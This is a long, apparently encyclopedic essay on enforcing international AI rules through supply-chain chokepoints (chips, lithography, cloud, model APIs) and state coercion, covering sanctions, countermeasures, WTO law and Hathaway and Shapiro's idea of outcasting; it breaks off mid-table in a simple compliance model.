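# Chokepoints and state coercion as ways to enforce international AI rules

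## What chokepoints and state coercion are

Enforcement of international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) is what states, companies and international bodies do when a government breaks a rule or lets its companies break one. States can pressure the offending government until it complies, or a supplier can withhold something the offender needs, such as advanced chips, rented computing or access to a model.

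Sovereign coercion is pressure that states put on another state to make it obey. It takes the form of sanctions, force, or countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful but that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer comply. It often enforces a binding obligation, which is a duty that a state has accepted under international law, usually by treaty.

Withholding works only at a chokepoint, which is a product or service that many depend on, few supply, and nobody can easily replace, so its suppliers can shut others out. A product with a single maker is not a chokepoint if few people need it, and a product that everyone buys from one firm stops being a chokepoint once customers can switch to a tolerable substitute. The gatekeeper is the company or state that decides who gets access. A chokepoint can have two gatekeepers, as when a company makes a machine and its home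 government must license each export.

The case for chokepoints in AI rests mostly on compute, meaning the processing power that trains and runs AI models and the chips that provide it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other inputs to a model and rates it highly on four properties. Outsiders can detect it, because a large training cluster holds thousands of chips and draws a great deal of power. Its owner can exclude others from it, because a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. Inspectors can count it, and very few firms produce it. Algorithms scored low on detection and exclusion; in the 1970s, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. These ratings are informed judgements, and only the claim about few producers comes with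 market figures, which date from 2024 or earlier and have since changed.

### The AI supply chain, step by step

The chain starts with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. Modern AI chips need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. According to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine*, ASML aims to build at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026, 36% more than in 2025. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on some 5,100 suppliers. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) argue from ASML's history that forecasts of commercial-scale EUV production in China should start from the late 2030s.

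Chinese firms are more optimistic. The startup Langdao Silex has unveiled a prototype EUV light source and promises to commercialise it within three to five years. But the prototype performs far below commercial requirements, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade, according to Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Even in the older deep ultraviolet technology, James (2026) put Chinese output at five machines a year against ASML's 130 in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Sastry and colleagues noted the argument that chipmakers without EUV could still produce high-end chips using substitutes, though significantly less efficiently.

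The next step is fabrication. Most companies that design AI chips own no factory and hire a contract manufacturer, or foundry. According to Counterpoint Research (2026), Taiwan's TSMC took 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung of South Korea 6% and China's SMIC 5%. A second tracker, TrendForce, gave TSMC a similar share of 72.5% for the second quarter, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Both trackers count every kind of chip, including cheap power-management parts for household electronics. TSMC's share is probably higher for the most advanced AI chips.

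An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it working. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, so shares can shift quickly even when the suppliers stay the same. Chinese competition is further along in ordinary memory chips, where CXMT, a Chinese firm, went from 4% to 10% of the market over the same year.

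Packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. The main packaging process for AI chips is TSMC's CoWoS. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, wrote in March that TSMC had raised CoWoS capacity to 125,000 wafers a month. TSMC is therefore the gatekeeper at two successive steps, and a customer who loses access to its factories probably loses the packaging too.

Chip design is less concentrated in one company than it was. Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The 2024 figure that people still quote, over 90%, is not comparable because it covered only graphics processors for data centres and left out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of AI compute, according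 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Huawei is the only Chinese company of the five, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected it to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

All of this hardware is scarce. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). When chips are scarce, a seller that refuses one customer can find another buyer for every chip, while the refused customer has nowhere else to go. A glut would weaken the chokepoint even if no new supplier entered the market.

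Most users rent these chips from cloud companies, in a market that is less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of worldwide cloud spending, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). These figures cover all cloud services, including storage and databases. Ownership of AI chips looks more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. However, much of that compute is not for rent, because these companies also train and run their own models on it.

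Developers are at the end of the chain. They sell access to their models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. Some developers are moving up the chain, and Haranas's figures now list Anthropic, with 2% of the market, and OpenAI, with about 1%, as cloud providers. A developer can close an account at any moment, so this is the fastest chokepoint to close, but it may also be the easiest to get around. Sastry and colleagues counted only tens of organisations working at the frontier in 2024, but they rated trained models much harder to track than chips, since anyone who gets hold of a copy can run it on relatively little hardware. Developers can't cut off access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters.

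### Who authorises the pressure, and what it acts on

Ways of enforcing international AI rules differ in who authorises the pressure and what it acts on. The authority may come from a group of states, a single state, a company or a treaty. The pressure may act on the violating state as such or on some input it depends on. Arguments about enforcement often treat "treaties" and "chokepoints" as alternatives, but a treaty can authorise pressure on a chokepoint. Four combinations of authority and target matter in practice.

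| Case | Who authorises it | What it acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| States acting on a state | A group of states | The violating state | Sanctions that freeze a government's foreign assets |
| A state acting through a bottleneck | One state, by national law | A product its companies supply | Export controls on AI chips |
| A company acting on its own terms | The company | Its own product | A developer's ban on customers in certain countries |
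| A treaty directing a bottleneck | The treaty's members | A product the members' companies supply | A ban on selling the product to non-members |

The treaty ban combines a binding obligation with a chokepoint. The members agree on a rule and on withholding a needed product from whoever stays outside it. This is a form of what the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call outcasting, which means enforcing a rule without force by denying the violator the benefits of cooperation. So evidence that a trade ban under a treaty worked is weak evidence that a company's country ban would work, even though both cut off access.

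Sanctions and export controls can look alike, since many sanctions consist of refusing to sell things. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask what the measure achieves if the violator never changes its mind. Freezing a government's assets doesn't stop the forbidden activity if the government is willing to bear the loss, but refusing to sell it lithography machines slows the activity either way. The same refusal can also pressure the government to comply, if sales will resume when it does.

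### A forbidden training run

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations without a prior safety review. Governments have already used similar thresholds. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's executive order, since revoked, which required companies to report on models above 10²⁶.

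The threshold is a total for the whole training run, so it can be converted into chips and days. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If the run achieves 40% of that, one chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A cluster of 30,000 such chips reaches the threshold after 97 days, and newer chips would reach it sooner. Suppose one member state lets a national laboratory start such a run without review.

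Enforcing a treaty first requires verification, meaning checks on whether a party is keeping the agreement. A building full of chips is hard to hide, but inspectors can't tell from the building alone how long a run has been going or what it is for. Bernabei and colleagues discussed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would track the flow of chips and check that developers use them as they say. They also asked who would trust the inspectors, and with which commercial secrets. Building such an agency is slow. The first American proposals for international control of nuclear material came in 1946, and the speech that started serious talks came seven years later. Negotiating the IAEA's statute took three more years, and it came into force a year after that.

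If the agency exists and reports a breach, the laboratory's government may answer that the run stopped at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, or that it was two separate runs. The other members then have to resolve that dispute, demand a halt, and agree on sanctions that cost their own exporters money. If the pressure works, the government stops the run, submits to the review and perhaps admits inspectors the next time. If the members take longer than 97 days, the state will already have the model when the sanctions begin.

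A chokepoint's effect depends almost entirely on where the chips are. If the laboratory rents them from a foreign cloud company, the company can end the service and stop the run that day, provided it knows who its customer is and what the customer is doing. If the laboratory owns its 30,000 chips, a ban on further sales doesn't affect this run. It has an effect when the laboratory wants to replace broken chips or build a bigger cluster. A ban on lithography machines has an effect even later, and only if the violator was trying to make its own chips. Cutting off access to a foreign developer's API would hardly affect the training run.

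The violator might be the United States, where Nvidia and the three largest cloud companies are based. These companies would then have to cut off their own government's laboratory. ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix are based abroad and could in principle withhold their products, at enormous cost to themselves, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running.

A gatekeeper can act quickly because it needs no vote and no finding of breach, but this lets it act just as quickly against a state that has broken no rule. Cutting off a laboratory's rented chips does not guarantee that it will accept a safety review, because it may look for other chips instead.

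### Five questions for any measure

The example turns on five questions, and they apply equally to a sanction, an export control, a company's ban and a treaty's trade ban.

1. Does the measure reach the violator? A state that owns its chips, smuggles them or makes them at home may be out of range. So may a developer of a small specialised model, which Sastry and colleagues warned can be dangerous without using much compute.

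2. Does it spare others? Sanctions on a whole economy hit people who never trained a model, and a cloud ban on a country also shuts out its hospitals and universities. Sastry and colleagues proposed leaving small-scale computing out of controls altogether, partly for this reason.

3. Does it change conduct, or only withhold means? A government that accepts safety reviews has changed what it does. A government that cannot buy chips may want exactly what it wanted before, and may get it a few years later.

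4. Does it last? The answer differs a lot along the chain. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, while SK Hynix lost 14 percentage points of the high-bandwidth memory market in a single year. Better algorithms also wear a compute control down, because the same result then takes fewer chips.

5. Does it enforce an agreed rule, or the gatekeeper's own policy? The distinction can matter even among allies. France's AI Commission, as Bernabei and colleagues reported, objected that the provisions of Biden's executive order helped to reinforce American dominance by slowing the development of AI elsewhere. A government that sees a safety measure this way has little reason to help enforce it, and some reason to build its own supply.

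## Why international law is weakly enforced

A treaty that limits training runs would bind only the states that chose to join it. The Charter of the United Nations rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members, so a majority of states cannot legislate for the rest. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, provides that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. A state that joins must keep the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it, but it can usually leave.

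### Exit, courts and the veto

Arms control treaties tend to make leaving easy. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can withdraw on 90 days' notice if, in its own judgement, extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example needed 97 days to reach the threshold. If the AI treaty had the same exit clause, a government could give notice, start the run that day, and pass the threshold a week after its obligations ended. A legal dispute over whether it had breached the duty of prior review could last much longer than the run. Where a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention by default bars parties from leaving unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party that may leave must then give twelve months' notice.

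The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, hears disputes between states, but only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. They can do that for a single case, through a clause in a treaty, or by a general declaration in advance. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom has a general declaration in force. Nicaragua relied on an earlier US declaration in 1984 to sue the United States for supporting rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. When the Court decided that it could hear the case, the United States left the proceedings and withdrew its declaration. The Court ruled against it in 1986. If the losing state ignores a judgment, the winner can ask the Security Council to act on it. Nicaragua did so, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

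The UN Security Council can order all UN members to impose economic sanctions if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) describes how this worked against Libya. In 1992 the Council ordered aviation, arms and diplomatic sanctions over the bombing of two airliners. Libya eventually surrendered the suspects for trial, and the Council lifted the sanctions in 2003. The CouncilLimited its 1963 arms embargo against apartheid South Africa to a voluntary one because Britain and France objected to punitive measures, and made it mandatory only fourteen years later. The veto is a bigger obstacle for AI, since the United States and China lead the field and either can block sanctions against itself.

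### What a wronged state may do alone

A state that gets no help from a court or the Council can take countermeasures. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the limits on countermeasures in articles 49 to 54 of its text on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. The UN General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments (Tams, 2002).

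Suppose state A starts the unreviewed training run, and state B wants to suspend a trade agreement with A in response. B must first call on A to comply, announce what it plans to do, and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The suspension must aim to make A stop and repair the harm, not to punish A. It must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. B may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, and A's breach does not excuse B from its obligations to other states. Once A complies, B must end the suspension. If it turns out that A broke no rule, B may itself have broken international law by suspending the agreement.

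The rules suit some disputes well, such as those in which a single state is injured and can respond in kind. In 1978 an American airline was flying passengers to London and moving them to a smaller plane for Paris. France thought the change of planes violated the two countries' air services agreement, and sent a flight back to London without letting anyone off. The United States responded on the same routes by ordering French airlines to file their flight schedules, which partly suspended a benefit of the agreement. It lifted the order when both governments accepted arbitration. The tribunal found that France had breached the agreement and that the American response was proportionate.

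With an AI treaty it's less clear who the injured state is, especially if a government has trained a model without review and nothing has gone wrong yet. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, every party is injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others. An AI treaty might meet that test if each state holds back only because the rest do. Otherwise the other members can demand that the training run stop, but their right to take countermeasures is uncertain. The Commission called the practice of such countermeasures controversial and "embryonic", and article 54 preserves only a right to take "lawful measures". The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid the problem by stating that a forbidden training run injures every party.

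Under the articles, a measure also does not qualify as a countermeasure if the state intends to keep a rival behind whatever the rival does, because the rival could not end the measure by complying. A gatekeeper may well have this aim.

### Why technology makes it harder

The same fermenter can produce a vaccine or anthrax, and the same computing cluster can train a translation model or a model that breaks into an enemy's networks. Treaty drafters therefore often ban a purpose instead of a thing, and inspectors have trouble determining what a thing is being used for.

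The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no verification body. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty, joined it, and then expanded a secret weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Governments then spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

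Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members declare their stocks and relevant factories to an organisation in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check them. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another member's site. By 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. The treaty also bars members from selling the more dangerous classes of listed chemicals to non-members.

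Even this treaty proved hard to enforce against Syria, which joined in 2013 and handed over a declared stockpile. The organisation's investigators later found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine after the handover. Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation in 2017, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Nobody had a strong sanction to impose, even though the inspectors had established the facts.

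A large training cluster is as conspicuous as a chemical plant, but a finished model can spread like a microbe, so inspecting training is probably more promising than looking for models afterwards. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that developers' frontier work can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

But governments may refuse that much access. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a tradeoff between security and transparency: monitoring intrusive enough to check how a state uses its AI agents would probably also reveal sensitive information. The United States objected to the biological protocol on similar grounds. The article proposes building agents that carry out a government's instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty. That would prevent some violations instead of punishing them, but other states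 would still need a way to check which agents a government was really using.

Private companies also do most of the work in AI, but treaties bind states, so a government has to turn the treaty into domestic law and then apply that law to companies it may rely on for its own defence. *Code of War* (Bechrakis, 2026) raises the related question of who bears responsibility under international criminal law when privately designed systems shape the use of force long before anyone reaches a battlefield.

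Treaties can also be slow to update. When attackers used the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, it was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals for declaration and inspection. Members added it in November 2019, the first change to the lists since the treaty began. The delay mattered less because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. Drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice between a ban on dangerous purposes, which doesn't go out of date but is hard to check, and a specific limit on computation, such as 10²⁶ operations, which is easier to check but means less as algorithms improve.

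### Law without police

All this makes it tempting to say that international law is weak because it has no police. Hathaway and Shapiro think that is a mistake about what enforcement is. The sceptic they have in mind reasons as follows:

1. A system of rules is law only if somebody enforces it.
2. Enforcement means that the system's own officials use physical force or threaten to.
3. International law has almost no officials who can do that.
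4. So international law isn't really law, and it cannot affect states' behaviour as law does.

Hathaway and Shapiro accept for the sake of argument that law needs enforcement. They agree that international law has hardly any police, but they deny that enforcement requires police.

Their main counterexamples are medieval. Iceland had courts and legislation but no king or police. When a court declared someone an outlaw, other Icelanders had to refuse him help, and the person who had won the case was supposed to kill him. The Catholic Church did not allow itself to use force, so it denied offenders the sacraments and, in serious cases, forbade other Christians to deal with them. Modern governments do milder versions of this. For example, the US federal government withholds money from a state that neglects a federal programme rather than sending in the army.

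A sceptic could reply that these were stopgaps, which people dropped once they had proper states. Hathaway and Shapiro answer that Icelanders were proud of having no king, and that the Church thought violence would taint its mission. The Church is an imperfect example, however, because in England the Crown backed excommunication with force, imprisoning people who had stayed excommunicated for forty days.

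They draw the idea of external outcasting from these cases. In external outcasting, a legal body makes the rule and others, usually states, enforce it by withholding benefits. If a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) loses a case and won't comply, the WTO authorises the winner to raise tariffs against it but imposes no penalty itself. Universal Postal Union treaties have let members stop exchanging mail with a state that breaks the rules.

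In the simplest kind of outcasting, the injured state may withhold a proportionate amount of the same kind of benefit it lost, without a court's approval. Hathaway and Shapiro identify five design choices in which a legal system can depart from this model, usually to address a particular problem.

| Design choice | Simplest version | Alternative, and the reason for it | Example of the alternative |
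|---|---|---|---|
| Is withholding a duty? | States may withhold | States must withhold, because it costs them too much to volunteer | UN sanctions on Libya |
| Who finds the breach? | Each state judges for itself | A court or other body decides first, because states might exclude others too readily | WTO trade retaliation |
| Which benefit? | The same kind that the violator denied | A different kind, because copying the violation would be wrong or pointless | Threat of expulsion from the Council of Europe for torture |
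| How much? | In proportion to the harm | No such ceiling, which allows a stronger penalty | UN economic sanctions |
| Who takes part? | Injured states only | Other members too, because the injured state may be too weak alone | Universal Postal Union |

A rule on dangerous training runs, like the rule against torture, is hard to enforce through reciprocity. If one member conducts an unreviewed run, the others can't sensibly respond with unreviewed runs of their own, so they need something else to withhold. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer withholds trade in the listed chemicals, and an AI treaty could withhold chips.

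Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge three limits to outcasting. It needs benefits to withdraw, and Burma in 2011 was already so isolated that other states had little left to deny it. It also requires states to detect violations, and the difficulty of doing so has long hampered rules against tankers discharging oil at sea. Finally, it favours powerful states. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend intellectual property obligations worth $21 million a year. By 2011 Antigua had not done so. It bought 58% of its imports from the United States and relied on the country for security.

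They consider nonviolence the most serious limit of outcasting. A port can forbid an unsafe tanker to sail, but the crew may sail anyway unless someone stops the ship. This is less of a problem when the benefit being denied can come only from those withholding it. A state that refuses to sell chips doesn't need the buyer to respect the decision, so withholding future chips is a favourable case for outcasting.

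The examples are good evidence that exclusion can enforce law, but they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds, because Hathaway and Shapiro chose them to illustrate types of scheme and did not count failures.

If Hathaway and Shapiro are right, treaties already enforce rules by shutting violators out, which they call outcasting. Chokepoints differ in who decides and in where the benefit comes from. In the WTO, a panel finds the breach and the injured state withholds the benefit. Under a national export control, one government writes the rule, decides who is a danger and withholds the product. Hathaway and Shapiro answer worries about sovereignty by pointing out that outcasting takes away only benefits that the treaty itself created. A government that bans chip sales can't use that defence, because its targets were buying chips on the market without having joined a treaty.

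### The AI rules that exist

There is little international AI law to enforce. The main binding text is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members, and it had not reached that number a year later. Its parties commit to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention excludes national defence, largely exempts research and development, and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. Parties must report to a conference and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, but the convention has no trade sanctions and no court of its own. A party that started the forbidden run from the earlier example would probably not be violating the convention.

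Other recent texts create no binding obligations. On 9 November 2026, six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) and four non-governmental organisations signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The Élysée published the text as a press release, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as a diplomatic statement, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

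*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the Call lacked teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. A signatory that ignored the Call would risk little more than embarrassment.

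Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue between governments. According to a commentary on Singapore Law Watch, UN processes move slowly, but the dialogue is valuable because every country has a seat, unlike in clubs of powerful states or companies.

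In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology leaders' own warnings about AI show an urgent need for international legal efforts to regulate it. A post on Völkerrechtsblog argues for a dedicated AI institution, similar to the IAEA for nuclear technology, and describes China as the first major power to formally propose one, in July 2025.

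### Whether chokepoint measures are themselves lawful

A state may refuse to trade with another unless it has promised otherwise. The International Law Commission calls such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion and gives embargoes as an example. The limits on countermeasures don't apply to retorsion, so the state doesn't have to wait for the other to breach an obligation, give notice or keep its response proportionate.

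Most states, however, belong to the WTO. Article XI of its treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, forbids members to ban or restrict exports to one another, by licence or any other means except duties and taxes, with a few exceptions. The United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are all members. On its face, a licence requirement that keeps AI chips from Chinese buyers breaches Article XI. WTO rules also require members to get authorisation before retaliating against another member's trade violation, so a member cannot simply call its chip ban a countermeasure.

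The usual defence is Article XXI, which lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken during war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in Ukraine's case against Russian transit restrictions. It held that panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to it, but it found for Russia. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs.

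Restrictions on chips have a stronger claim to the WTO's security exception, Article XXI, than restrictions on steel, because armed forces use chips for AI and some of the buyers supply armed forces. The claim weakens as controls extend to hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses. It may be weaker still if the purpose is safety, because a government that trains models without review has not obviously created an emergency in international relations. Article XX, which allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, might fit better, but it forbids arbitrary discrimination. A state would struggle to defend a ban on one rival while its allies trained similar models without review. A Security Council order would remove most of the doubt, since Article XXI also covers action under the UN Charter to keep the peace, but any permanent member could veto it. Members of a treaty could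 agree in advance that the others may cut off their supplies, but non-members would keep whatever WTO rights they had.

There may never be an authoritative ruling on whether American chip controls are legal. China filed a WTO complaint against them in December 2022, and it had produced no ruling three years later. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a state that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing. The controls also cover some chips that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, and governments disagree about how far one state may regulate conduct on another's territory.

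Remote access to chips or models is a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has no general ban on export restrictions like the one in Article XI. A state therefore probably has more freedom to restrict cloud computing than chips. A company that closes accounts on its own initiative breaks no WTO rule, because those rules bind governments, though it may be liable under contract or competition law. WTO rules can apply if a government is behind the decision. In the 1980s Japan pressed its chipmakers not to export below cost, without formally forbidding it, and in 1988 a trade panel found that this informal pressure breached Article XI.

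## How control of a bottleneck gives power over others

A cut-off works only at a chokepoint, whether or not it is lawful. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how the world economy came to contain so many chokepoints and why only a few governments can exploit them.

### How networks grow hubs

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or data centres, and the ties between them. In most large economic networks a few nodes, the hubs, have far more ties than the rest. This can happen without anyone planning it, because newcomers are slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many connections, so early leads grow. Many services also become more useful to each customer as others join, and firms at the centre learn from the traffic they handle, which makes them more attractive partners. Once a hub exists, a single user gains little by leaving unless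 the others leave too.

SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send each other payment instructions, is one of Farrell and Newman's two main cases. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that one New York bank was building, and in doing so they created a hub that governments could later use. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to about 11,000 institutions by 2016, when it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

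The theory probably fits payments better than chips, because the bottlenecks in the AI supply chain have a somewhat different origin. Banks join SWIFT because other banks use it, so a rival payment system fails unless thousands of banks switch together. ASML's position instead comes from decades of accumulated know-how that would be expensive to reproduce. A rival lithography machine only has to work well enough for one customer, and a government with enough money and patience could work on that engineering problem alone.

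### Cutting off and watching

A government with authority over a hub can deny others access to it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else.

Governments have used SWIFT both to gather information and to cut off banks. In 1992 SWIFT refused to give its records to an international body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury demanded them by subpoena, and SWIFT found this hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used the data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012 a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT itself if it kept serving Iranian banks, the European Union banned it from serving those on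 its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran made its return to the system a priority in the nuclear talks, and the 2015 agreement lifted the ban.

Both effects require a government to have legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. If several governments share jurisdiction, they may have to act together. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, so the United States might have struggled to cut off Iran in 2012 against united European opposition. The EU had no institution equivalent to the US Treasury's sanctions office.

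In the other main case, the internet, the United States had jurisdiction but only some of the necessary institutions. Its agencies could compel technology companies to hand over foreigners' data, but they had few legal means of making those companies exclude other countries. Successive presidents also thought an open internet served American interests. Export-control law has since filled part of that legal gap, and in June 2026 the government used it to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

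Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, finds the same division in American law. The power to disable a service comes mainly from sanctions and export-control statutes. It applies to American inputs, so it can reach a European-owned service that runs on American chips, and it put the email of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor at risk. The power to obtain data comes from surveillance law and from the CLOUD Act, which lets authorities demand data that an American company controls abroad. A customer who holds the only encryption key can limit the power to obtain data, but encryption does not prevent a cut-off. It also does not fully protect data while a chip is processing it, which is a serious gap for anyone training a model on rented hardware.

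Enforcing an AI rule takes both the power to find violations and the power to respond to them. A cloud company can at least see who is renting its chips and how many, while a company that sells chips usually learns little about what the buyer does with them.

Sometimes a threat to cut off access works without being carried out. In February 2026, as Chavez recounts, the Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, and the Treasury never finalised the measure. However, MBaer was already in serious trouble in Switzerland, so the case is weak evidence of how a healthy target would react.

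Some markets have no single point of control. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has too many sellers. They also say that states with few ties to the world economy have less to lose. They describe their two cases as a plausibility probe. The cases show that the mechanism exists, but not how often governments get what they want by using it.

### Testing the four properties of compute

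Sastry and colleagues argue for governing compute because it can be detected and counted, people can be denied access to it, and few producers make it. Each of these properties holds for some things an AI rule might cover but not for others.

Large sites are easy to detect. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts. A government could try to hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, but as of 2024 nobody was known to have hidden an AI supercomputer this way (Sastry et al., 2024). Chip shipments are harder to detect because chips, unlike uranium, don't give off radiation. Developers may also learn to split a training run across many small sites.

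Exclusion depends on who holds the chips, as the difference between the rented and the owned cluster showed. It also achieves little once a trained model is public. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model that Meta had extensively tested for safety, with one graphics processor and $200. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium but concede that the comparison fails here. Someone who downloads a trained model doesn't need the compute to train it, whereas someone with a bomb design still needs the uranium.

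Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, but the number of operations used to train a model is only a proxy for how dangerous it is. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the earlier example. President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. Better algorithms make such thresholds less effective over time, but Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so controls can still apply to them. They accept, however, that controls may only delay others from getting a given capability. A treaty meant to ban a capability permanently therefore could not rely on compute controls alone.

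Compute compares best with nuclear technology in how concentrated its supply is. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while EUV machines have one. Concentration also makes controls easier to target. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, so a control on them can leave nearly all other computing unaffected. However, concentration is also the advantage a gatekeeper is most likely to erode by using it, because each refusal to supply gives the buyer another reason to pay for a separate supply chain.

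### A model of compliance

A small model shows how these facts combine. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. A state is deciding whether to break a rule, and five quantities matter:

- G is what it gains by breaking the rule.
- L is what it loses if the gatekeeper cuts it off and it has no substitutes.
- s is the share of L that substitutes make good.
- p is the chance that the gatekeeper cuts it off after a violation.
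- q is the chance that the gatekeeper cuts it off even though it complied.

If the state breaks the rule, it can expect G − p(1 − s)L. If it complies, it can expect −q(1 − s)L, since it may lose access anyway. So it complies when

G < (p − q)(1 − s)L.

Let G be 10 and L be 40.

| Situation | p | q | s | (p − q)(1 − s)L | Does the state comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable gatekeeper, poor substitutes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 16 | Yes |
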